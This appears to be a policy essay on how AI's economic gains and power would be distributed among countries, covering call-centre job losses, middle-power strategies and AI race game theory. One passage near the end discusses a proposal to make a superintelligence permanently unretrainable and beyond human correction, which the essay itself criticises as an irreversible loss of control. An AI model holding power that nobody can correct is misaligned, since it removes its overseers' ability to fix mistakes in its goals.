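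1. AI companies won't keep most of the surplus. AI is useful only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands, and the owners of these will want a share. Makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value, and several AI companies selling similar products may bid each other's prices down.
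2. Most of those factories, workers and brands are outside the United States, so most of the value will arise there too.

If both steps are right, a large part of the gains will go to people in other countries. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that AI companies keep 20% of the surplus and that the United States has a quarter of the resources that AI must be combined with. The rest of the world, including China, then gets 60%. If China has another fifth of these resources, countries outside the leading group get 44%. If AI companies keep 60% of the surplus instead, those countries get 22%.

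Forethought presents the argument as a hope, not a forecast, and says it depends on access to frontier AI. A German carmaker denied access could combine its factories only with open models, while its American competitors used something better. In the same essay, Forethought imagines that the United States could end up producing 99% of the world's output if other countries do nothing to prevent it.

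The argument also depends on the other resources staying scarce. If AI can replace expert knowledge and robots can replace physical labour, both will be worth less. Factories and power plants should keep their value longer because they take years to build. Germany, Japan and South Korea have many of them, but Kenya has few. In poor countries, some of the best factories and brands belong to foreign companies, which can move their share of the surplus abroad.

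### How a country can lose

An American bank that hires a call centre in Manila pays for wages, rent and electricity in the Philippines. The workers pay tax and spend most of the rest nearby. If the bank replaces the call centre with AI, the money goes to an American AI company and the owners of its data centres. If the service also gets cheaper, the benefit goes to the bank's American customers.

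Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base" even if it raises growth. A country that uses AI but doesn't build it is especially exposed, because much of the profit that replaces the lost wages goes to foreigners, and its government may not be able to tax that profit.

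The losses can also be political. Foreign companies that depend on a country's workers have a reason to want good relations with its government, and they lose it when AI does the work. Anton Leicht thinks even Europeans could become richer in absolute terms and still lose the power to refuse American demands over land, military bases or resources. The change might be smaller for the Philippines, since a bank unhappy with the government there could always have moved its call centre to India.

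More broadly, Leicht believes that countries that don't build frontier AI will, by default, suffer the disruption it brings and miss most of the benefits. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes how this could happen in middle-income countries. They might host data centres without any say over how companies use them, or supply low-paid workers to label data, while imported AI products drive local firms out of business.

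### What has happened to call centres?

Call centres are a good place to look for early losses, because AI can already do much of the work and clients can change suppliers quickly. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, reported that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

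The fall is modest, at about 2% a year, though the latest quarter was the worst so far. The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from comparing call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two used to grow together. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, whereas a general economic slump would have hurt both.

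Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs in these countries move into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These losses could grow if AI agents cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, as the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said they could.

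The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion.

Both sets of figures can be right. The worldwide decline began in high-income countries, so Philippine call centres may have gained some of the work that American and European ones lost. The Philippine figures cover 2025, while the worldwide ones run well into 2026. An industry can also keep growing while AI slows its growth. The Philippine industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million. But the old target was probably unrealistic, since it required growth of 9.6% a year.

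AI can also create work for call centres abroad. Translation software makes it easier to serve customers who speak another language. Research cited by Fortune (2026) found that an early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suspects that AI is now having a similar effect on labour. AI assistants also help customer support workers resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Employment can grow if clients respond to the lower cost by buying much more support, but if they buy only a little more, call centres will need fewer workers.

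Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000. Industry leaders quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) attributed the losses to low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. Leaders trying to win new contracts have a reason not to tell clients that software can do the job, though the hurricane may well have contributed. American politicians are considering measures to bring call-centre work back to the United States, so if Philippine employment falls next year, AI may not be the main reason.

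### Are poor countries falling behind?

Few workers in poor countries have office jobs, which protects them from AI and also limits what they can gain from it. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) compares the share of jobs in each position:

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
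| Jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

On these figures, poorer countries have nearly as much to gain as rich ones and much less to lose. Data on job advertisements are consistent with the smaller losses. In a sample of 84 economies, the release of ChatGPT reduced advertisements in high-income countries for jobs that AI can easily replace, but the effect elsewhere was small and statistically insignificant. Georgieva sees no impact on the overall job market so far, although employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10% fewer workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

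The gains are less certain, because people have to use AI to benefit from it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. An internet user in a high-income country was therefore 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although the share of jobs suited to AI was three times as high in high-income countries. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology.

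Price can't explain most of that gap, since ChatGPT has a free version. Many people lack reliable electricity, a fast connection or a model that works well in their language. Firms without AI mainly blame cost and a lack of knowledge. Cheaper models solve only part of this problem, so outside countries will probably gain less from the price war than one would expect from the prices alone.

Use is higher among established companies. The World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand in 2026, and found that about 20% had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. The figures were 10% and 24% for AI agents and automated workflows, which can save more labour.

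If these differences last, AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries even while both grow. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises average potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing economies. These projections are based on current patterns of use, but poor countries have sometimes adopted AI quickly. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release.

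Leicht's claim is too strong for most poor countries today, because AI has brought them little disruption or benefit. It fits service exporters better. Kenya, for example, can lose contracts because a company in London uses AI, but has to use AI itself to benefit. In South Asia, hiring slowed more at the local branches of multinational companies than at local firms, and AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace.

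Even a small number of such jobs can matter a great deal. Information technology, finance and professional services provided 2% of Kenya's jobs between 2006 and 2019, but 19% of its growth. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also tried to build service exports, in a region where some countries' youth unemployment exceeds 25%. If AI prevents such exports from growing, a country may never get the jobs it was counting on, and job-loss statistics will not include them.

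The IMF's latest figures for the whole economy are harder to interpret. Its October 2026 outlook described "a split global economy", according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), with chip-making countries growing and energy importers outside the technology supply chain under pressure. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports how concentrated growth is, but large economies account for most of the world's growth in any year. A war in the Middle East had also raised energy prices, so a country that imports oil and makes no chips would have struggled in 2026 even without AI.

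### A worked example

Imagine a service exporter loosely based on the Philippines. It earns $40 billion a year from outsourcing, which employs 1.9 million people. The other assumptions are arbitrary:

- Three-quarters of the outsourcing revenue stays in the country as wages, rent, taxes and local profits.
- Foreign clients give 20% of the work to AI. This costs the country 380,000 jobs and $6 billion a year in local income.
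- The displaced workers eventually find jobs that replace half of this income, which reduces the annual loss to $3 billion.
- The rest of the economy produces $450 billion a year, and AI raises this by 1%, or $4.5 billion.
- If AI companies compete, they take 20% of that gain in fees. A single supplier would take 80%.

With competing suppliers, the country keeps $3.6 billion of the gain from using AI. With a single supplier, it keeps $0.9 billion. Subtracting the lost income gives the overall result:

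| Annual gain or loss | Before displaced workers find new jobs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | −$2.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Single supplier | −$5.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Competition turns a lasting loss into a small gain for a country outside the leading group, but only after some bad years. The result depends heavily on how much the country uses AI. To break even in the long run, it needs AI to raise the output of the rest of its economy by about 0.8% if suppliers compete, or by 3.3% if there is only one supplier. Georgieva expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, and a country that matched this would pass 0.8% within two years. A country that used AI as little as many poor countries now do might take much longer.

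Even if the country gains in the long run, its government may lose revenue. Outsourcing companies are easier to tax than many other sources of income because they are large and keep proper accounts. Suppose the government collects 20% of the income they generate but only 10% of other income. It would lose $1.2 billion in tax from the lost contracts and recover $0.3 billion from the workers' new jobs and $0.36 billion from the gains of using AI. The government would then have about $0.5 billion less each year to spend on retraining or unemployment benefits, even though the country as a whole would be $0.6 billion richer.

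The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. The remaining call centres might use AI to win new clients. Local firms might need years to learn to use it, which would make the early losses worse. The people who gain would also be different from the people who lose, so a 45-year-old call-centre worker in Cebu could be worse off even if the country gained slightly overall.

### Which losses come from racing?

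Most of the contracts would be lost to AI even without the race, but the race leaves less time to adjust. Call-centre workers change jobs often, so in a slower transition more of them would leave before employers had to dismiss them. Schools and universities would also have time to stop training people for jobs that were about to disappear.

In the worked example, the country would avoid most of the bad years if AI came from a single supplier that didn't rush. That supplier would also charge more, which would protect some jobs because clients would have less reason to replace workers with software. A lower price would help a hospital in Manila but hurt a nearby call centre.

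If the single supplier's high price kept half of the threatened contracts in the country, the annual loss after adjustment would be $0.6 billion instead of $2.1 billion. Compared with this monopoly, the race would leave the country $1.8 billion a year worse off while its workers looked for new jobs, and $1.2 billion a year better off afterwards. If the adjustment took three years, the country would need another four and a half years to make up the difference. A country that exports few services would be better off with the race from the start, at least economically, because it has little to lose from cheap AI.

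Some of the gains don't depend on a race either. Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana used AI weather forecasts to decide what to spend on their crops, and some saved as much as $560. Kenya's courts have used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases to mediators. The World Bank finds that most of the visible gains in public services come from predictive AI of this kind, which is generally much cheaper to build than a frontier model and would exist even if the leading companies slowed down.

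The chip-making countries benefit from the race more directly. Companies that fear falling behind order more chips than a company without rivals would. Georgieva credits the AI boom with raising growth in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. Taiwan and South Korea would lose orders if the race slowed.

Other countries would also suffer if the competition ended in a crash. The largest cloud companies issued less than 1% of investment-grade corporate bonds two years ago and now issue 10%. They also invest in AI labs, which spend the money on the same companies' data centres. Georgieva warns that if AI developers' revenue disappoints, losses could spread among these companies and labs and then around the world, since investors in many countries own AI assets. AI services could also become more expensive if some of today's low prices depend on investors willing to wait for profits. A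 single supplier could also build too much, but it would not have to match a rival's spending.

A country that exports services would do best with several competing AI suppliers and a slower pace of development. In the worked example, it would then get the long-run gain of $0.6 billion without most of the bad years. Neither a race nor a monopoly is likely to produce this combination. An agreement between AI companies to slow down might, but the companies might also agree on prices.

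## What can countries outside the leading group do for themselves?

Outside countries can't control how fast AI improves or how much better the best models are than the cheap ones, but they can prepare. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a middle power should base its strategy on these two variables, the speed of progress and the frontier premium. Competition in the race speeds up progress. Export controls push the premium up, while Chinese labs that publish their models keep it down.

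### Four possible worlds

The two variables give four possible worlds. The worlds' names in this table come from the Carnegie paper, and most of the other entries are inferences from the variables.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Who does well | Who does badly | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States, and suppliers it can't replace | Countries with nothing it needs | Leverage in the supply chain |
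| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Trusted allies and rich customers | Countries that the leader distrusts or that can't pay | Deals for guaranteed access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise work quickly | Exporters of office work, slow-moving firms | Rapid adoption, help for displaced workers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Most buyers of AI | Countries short of electricity or skills | Steady adoption, adaptation to local needs |

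In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds AI that nobody else can copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, the labs learn to block distillation, and American chip controls hold, so China falls further behind. The US government can then restrict the best models, and it wants to because of their military uses. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June 2026 ban as the start of such a system.

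Under Tiered Access the best models are also far ahead, but a government has years to negotiate before a poor position does lasting harm. In Transform or Die, nearly everyone can get good AI. The danger is that foreign competitors reorganise around it first, so a bank in Frankfurt could lose its customers even with access to every model. Adopt for Advantage is the least dangerous of the four worlds, because a country that starts late can catch up.

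Progress is fast, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, a delay that matters little to an insurance office. But open models are six months or more behind in cyber ability, where a delay is more dangerous. A country today may therefore face Transform or Die in its offices and something closer to Chokepoint World in its cybersecurity agency.

Governments don't know which world is coming, and Winter-Levy and colleagues expect that the world may move from one to another. They therefore look for strategies that work in several. They favour leverage in the supply chain because it is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. This table compares it with the main alternatives:

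| Strategy | Cost | Time needed | Protects best against | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain leverage | Low if the industry exists | None if it exists, decades if not | A deliberate cut-off | The leader retaliates in trade or defence |
| Data centres for access | Mostly private money | 18 to 24 months | Worse commercial terms than Americans get | The US government overrules the company |
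| Alignment with one power | Little money, some independence | Months | Pressure from the other power | The patron changes its mind |
| National model | Billions of dollars | Several years | Losing foreign models for everyday work | The model falls too far behind |
| Joint frontier model | About $500 billion | At least two years | A complete and lasting cut-off | Members leave, or chips don't arrive |

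### Leverage in the supply chain

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, which is as strong a bargaining asset as any middle power could hope for. According to guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, it gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and instead attracted more American pressure. The United States could threaten Europe's security, its trade and its access to the global financial system, and the Netherlands could make no comparable threat. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so Washington already has some control over who can buy it.

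A threat to withhold chipmaking machines is more believable when the request behind it is modest. The Netherlands would be unlikely to stop ASML's exports to win a trade dispute, because ASML would lose most of its income. It might do so if American companies stopped selling chips to Europe. Brookings advises against making such threats, since they would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would prefer both sides to hold back because they see how much they depend on each other. But this restraint requires the US government to consider the consequences for its allies, and the June ban is evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

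Countries without a company like ASML can try to create new leverage. Taiwan's position in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s, so a government that starts now may be too late if the race is fast. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht suggests looking beyond chips to sectors that AI progress must pass through to affect the real world. For example, an AI might design a new medicine, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht describes a robot factory full of sensors, where a model proposes changes to the production line and learns from the results. Such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the model.

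Germany, Japan and South Korea have the engineers for this, but so does China. Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures that Brookings cites. The market is smaller but safer in hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers may refuse Chinese control at any price, so Brookings recommends concentrating there.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American labs would lead to further capture. The danger is real for a factory that can run on only one company's model, because it has no alternative when the contract comes up for renewal, but much smaller for one that can switch models. Leicht also worries that foreign investors will buy industrial companies before their owners realise what AI could make them worth,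 and he wants governments to screen such purchases.

### Data centres in exchange for access

AI companies are short of compute, and building data centres in the United States has become politically difficult. Leicht proposes that other countries offer these companies land, electricity and quick permits. In return, a company would guarantee the host's businesses access to the same models as its American customers. A large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so Leicht thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have a good chance of a deal.

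The companies would pay for most of the construction. Leicht estimates that a new AI project would pay around $50 billion for a gigawatt of data centres, including chips, which is more than Kenya's government spends in a year. The host country would still bear some costs. Caffarra lists energy subsidies and tax breaks among the incentives that supporters of such deals want Europe to offer.

The promise would come from a company, and the US government could overrule it. Leicht responds that a company with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby against restrictions. Lobbying might work when the restrictions are about commercial advantage, but it is less likely to when officials are frightened, as they were in June. Even if the lobbying succeeded, the host would have to meet American security standards for a model like Mythos.

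Leicht argues that the June ban would not have broken such an agreement, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. This is too generous to the US government, because its order applied only to foreigners. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, the next order could leave American customers unaffected. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, mentioned a Wired report that the ban was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company. US officials alleged that the company had ties to China. A deal that widens access could therefore lead to the kind of restriction it was meant to prevent.

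No country has yet obtained a guarantee of this kind. The United Arab Emirates struggled even to persuade the US government to let it import the chips. Norway negotiated over a large OpenAI data centre before access seemed urgent, and Microsoft has since taken over much of the project. Britain signed a technology agreement with the US government, but in December 2025 the US brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later backed away from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht concludes that dealing with companies is safer than dealing with the US government, although OpenAI's change of plan shows that companies can back out too.

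Forethought suggests two more ways to make it expensive to cut a country off. The country could use so much American AI that its suppliers couldn't afford to lose its business, or it could invest heavily in the companies in return for guaranteed access. Anthropic's shares have been on the stock market since November, but a government that buys them there gets no promise of access.

All these deals give the leading companies more money or compute. They may protect the host country, but they also help those companies race faster, and countries that make no deal share the risk.

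### Choosing a side

A country can also align itself with the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists this as one of four approaches to "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to develop, use and influence AI in line with its own interests. Alignment is quick and inexpensive, and for Japan or Poland it builds on an existing alliance.

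The main American offer is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain from critical minerals to finished models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in June 2026, after France initially opposed it. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both this organization and Pax Silica.

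Kazakhstan's approach may not remain possible. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said countries couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It isn't clear whether the department sent it. The draft didn't name China, so Brookings worries that the condition could also apply to a club of middle powers with no Chinese involvement.

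Aligning with a leading country works best under Tiered Access, where the leader has something valuable to give its friends and there is time to build trust. In a sprint to superintelligence, it becomes the Vassal's Wager, a bet that the leader will win, stay in control and remain friendly when it no longer needs allies.

### National models

Many governments want a model of their own. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, sovereignty over AI has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. South Korea has probably had the best return on its spending. Its government supports several competing groups of companies. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, though none matches the best American or Chinese systems.

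Japan has chosen a narrower goal. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in its Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, factories and transport. The project plans a general model for around 2028 and a more specialised one for robots around 2030. It will train them on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it still depends on American export policy.

Europe has been slower. In February 2025 the EU set a goal of €20 billion for AI gigafactories, its term for very large data centres. When it invited bids in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from EU funds, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The first gigafactories will probably open in mid-2028. By comparison, five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, mostly on AI infrastructure.

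Leicht doubts that a national "fast follower", a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier, is worth much. If the United States keeps selling its best models, a country can buy them. If it stops, a follower can no longer copy them or even see what to aim for, and a model a year behind won't protect against the newest cyberweapons.

A model that lags behind the best ones can still be useful as a backup. If a dispute cut Germany off from foreign AI services for three months, its hospitals and tax offices would be far better off with a model from the previous year than with none. Keeping copies of Chinese or other open-weight models on German machines would cost Germany much less than training its own. The case for paying to train a national model is strongest where foreign models do badly, as in neglected languages, or where a government can't trust a foreign developer, as in defence.

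### A $500 billion joint model

In a world where the best AI decides which countries are powerful and the United States can't be relied on to share it, a spare isn't enough. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, works out what it would take for middle powers to build a frontier model together. He puts the price at about $500 billion over four years and warns that his figures are rough:

| Item | Estimated cost |
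|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as help with energy bills | $80 billion |
| Salaries, and compensation for the shares that recruits give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and their technology | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
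| Use of foreign AI coding agents for 18 months | $3 billion |

Noetra will have about 1% as many chips, though each is more powerful. Even if the EU paid alone, the total cost of $125 billion a year would be under 1% of its annual output. The governments might also recover some of the money, since they would own a valuable company if the project succeeded.

Leicht would begin the project with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. Members would pay most of their share at the start and couldn't withdraw it. The lab would look like an American AI company, with about seven famous founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff. Many would come from the leading labs and bring those labs' methods with them, which Leicht compares to industrial espionage. If all went well, the project could release a frontier model about two years after starting.

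The United States could stop the project by blocking the chips, denying it American coding agents, or threatening to impose tariffs or reduce military cooperation. Leicht wants the members to answer any ban on chips by withholding the machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need to make them. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to argue for the project in Washington. But members would be using their best leverage to protect the lab and would have little left if it failed.

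Leicht estimated in June 2026 that delaying the project by six months would add at least $100 billion to its cost, because the leaders would be further ahead and chips would be harder to buy. By that estimate, the cost has already reached $600 billion. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen, and still prefers to integrate allied industries with American AI. He would reconsider if the United States blocked access deals and governments became willing to pay.

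He also rejects cheaper versions, because a lab that stops short of the frontier wouldn't solve the problem that justified building it. Ben Harack, whose proposal for a multinational project is described by the University of Oxford, disagrees. Harack argues that even if AI turns out to change little, the members will have strengthened their own AI industries. That is true, but $500 billion would be a very expensive way to do it. A smaller project makes sense for countries that expect a modest frontier premium, and they may not need a frontier model at all.

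### Would it add another racer?

A joint lab would also add a competitor to the race. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster and skill and safety carry equal weight, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. The exact figures matter less than the increase in risk, which is a serious objection to a joint lab. The lab would start well behind, and a competitor that is behind but has some hope of winning may take the greatest risks.

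The lab's government owners might be more careful than a private company's, because they would have voters to protect and no need to win customers quickly. They could require safety tests in the founding agreement, but Leicht's design keeps officials away from the technical work so that they don't slow it down, which would make such requirements harder to enforce. The lab would also be under great pressure to show results before its members lost patience.

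For a country like Brazil, which would neither own the lab nor be sure of access to it, the project's risks could easily outweigh its benefits. Brazil would gain another possible supplier, and the United States might become less dominant, but Brazil would also face one more developer that could cause a disaster.

Supply-chain leverage and access deals have the advantage of not creating a new frontier lab. Forethought advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI themselves, mainly because it doubts they could catch up.

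### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first and asks how Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could remain independent afterwards. Its plan has two stages, and success at either would be enough.

In the first stage, while AI is improving rapidly, these countries keep as much economic and military power as they can. They help the United States stay ahead of China and demand frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms American companies get and with comparable access for their armed forces. They also build factories, robots and batteries, which become more valuable when AI is plentiful. If the United States refuses to share, they must be willing to supply China instead.

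The United States might break a promise of access once it no longer needed its allies. Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if this happened. It expects this demand to be feasible only much later, once the world understands how far advanced AI could shift the balance of power.

The second stage applies if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first ask it to slow down. They would also demand that it design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it couldn't use its AI to conquer them.

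In the optimistic case, the United States gives up little, because it doesn't want to conquer Japan or Britain and gains from their cooperation. The pessimistic case is harder to dismiss, because the restriction is binding only if no future president can retrain the AI, replace it with a stronger one or bomb the computers it runs on. The United States would have to permanently hand over military and political power to the AI. Other countries would struggle to check that this had happened, since they would need to know whether the AI would win a fight against everyone trying to overrule it.

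Giving an AI power that nobody could take back would also be a deliberate loss of control. If its developers made a mistake in its goals, nobody could fix it, and the countries that demanded the arrangement would suffer with everyone else. Forethought expects a more gradual version in practice. Middle powers could start by asking to see the rules that govern AI in the US government and arguing that military AI should obey international law. These requests are much more realistic and would be worth making even if superintelligence never arrived.

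The first stage has its own weaknesses. Taiwan can hardly threaten to side with China, which claims the island, and Japan relies on American forces to protect it from China. The plan also works only while the United States fears losing to China. Countries that come to depend on selling help to one side have a reason to keep the race going, even though they share its dangers. Forethought acknowledges that stronger middle powers could lead to more wars and more reckless competition, but thinks they could also lead to more surviving democracies, less reliance on the American political system, and more pressure on the United States and China to slow down.

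### Would a coalition hold together?

Most of these plans work better if middle powers act together, and many experts doubt that they can. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) calls cooperation among middle powers an aspiration rather than something achievable. Their older dependence on American defence, finance and trade lets Washington pressure them one at a time, and an AI strategy can't remove that dependence.

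In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Lindsay Newman (2026) suggests that private companies, not states, are writing the rules for AI. If so, a coalition of governments may be bargaining with the wrong people. But the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models within hours, so a deal with the companies alone wouldn't be enough either.

The United States could offer each coalition member a separate deal. If five suppliers of chip technology each had a 90% chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that all five would refuse is only 59%. The coalition could survive some departures if the remaining members still made something irreplaceable. If only the Netherlands remained, it would be bargaining alone again.

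Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Leicht names Britain as a likely target for a tempting American offer, such as large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Britain may therefore be the country best placed to organise this cooperation, but also its least reliable member.

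guywj proposes a cheaper test than a joint model. Middle powers would first pool their leverage and use it to negotiate for access. The list of contributions, which comes from Judith Dada's article in The Economist, includes Dutch lithography, Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise in security. If the coalition fell apart, its members would have saved $500 billion. If it held but failed to win access, they could use the same organisation to build their own model. A failed attempt would still have a price, because the United States would have more reason to find other suppliers.

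Europe's joint industrial projects have included both successes and failures. Airbus became a leading aircraft maker because it was a company with its own money, clear responsibility for delivering aeroplanes, and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had an association that wrote standards, but it had little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

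Brookings concludes that governments should promise to buy AI as well as invest in it. EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they committed 1% of that to AI from European, Japanese and Korean suppliers, those suppliers would receive €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for gigafactories. The first customers might get worse or more expensive products, so the commitment makes most sense for power grids and hospitals, where being cut off from foreign AI would do the most harm.

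Small groups will probably manage this better than large ones. Brookings suggests that a few governments and industrial companies begin with a joint project based on Noetra's work, promise to buy the results, and admit more members later.

### What is left for poorer countries?

Kenya has no company like ASML, and it can't contribute tens of billions of dollars to a joint lab. Leicht would let countries outside the core group buy guaranteed access to the joint model without full membership or full voting rights, but even this requires money. Poor countries with critical minerals can offer them to Pax Silica or China, though mining leases give little protection against a leader that can buy elsewhere.

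The most useful thing most poor countries can do is make good use of the AI they can already get. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Jane Munga (2026) argues that Washington is concentrating on building the most advanced AI and missing a second race, over whose AI the world adopts. Munga writes that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers gives poor countries some bargaining power. A ministry in Nairobi can ask an American company to match the terms of a free Chinese model and insist on contracts that let it change suppliers.

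The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that adoption is the one AI race middle powers can still lead, because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. Adoption is harder for the least developed countries, which the paper says often lack both. Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa are in a better position, and according to Modern Diplomacy they are trying their own AI strategies without competing to build the most capable models.

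Countries can also share computing power that they can't afford separately. AI labs and cloud providers pooled theirs to offer Apertus, an open Swiss model, free to users worldwide (Taylor and Tan, 2025). A question to Apertus might go to a computer in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia, so no single government can easily switch the service off. African or Caribbean countries could run open models in the same way, each paying for a small part of the computing.

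These measures work well if the frontier premium stays small. In Chokepoint World, they would protect a poor country only from losing the AI it already had. A hospital in Nairobi could keep running a downloaded model whatever Washington and Beijing decided, but that model wouldn't protect it from attackers using much newer AI. The hospital would depend on richer countries to share software fixes and warnings, which no access deal so far requires them to do.

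## Could the leaders agree to slow down, and would others have a say?

Access deals and downloaded models can't protect a country from a war between the leaders or from an AI that nobody controls. The leaders could reduce both dangers by agreeing to slow down. Sceptics say neither will slow down, because whichever state stopped first would let the other win.

### When would a pause suit both leaders?

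Roussel and co-authors examine this objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race to superintelligence or pause for the sake of safety. A state that pauses may still get there first, but it loses speed. In the game, a winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, while a winner that raced causes one 15% of the time. The best choice depends on four variables:

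- Capability gap: how far the frontrunner leads in compute, research and wealth.
- Winner's advantage: how much a state loses when its rival wins safely instead, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence: how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technical uncertainty: how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes a lead count for less.

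In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster could be no worse than a bitter enemy's victory. Roussel and co-authors let it be many times worse, which makes a pause more attractive. Their game has four possible "worlds":

- Harmony: a catastrophe would cost so much that both states pause.
- Preemption: both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Trust: each state would pause if it were sure that the other would, but each would race if it expected the other to.
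- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the frontrunner's caution gives it a chance.

The table shows the boundaries between these worlds, calculated from the paper's formulas, for bitter rivals (a winner's advantage of 1) with low technical uncertainty (0.1). Each range covers values for the harm that uncontrolled superintelligence would cause.

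| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

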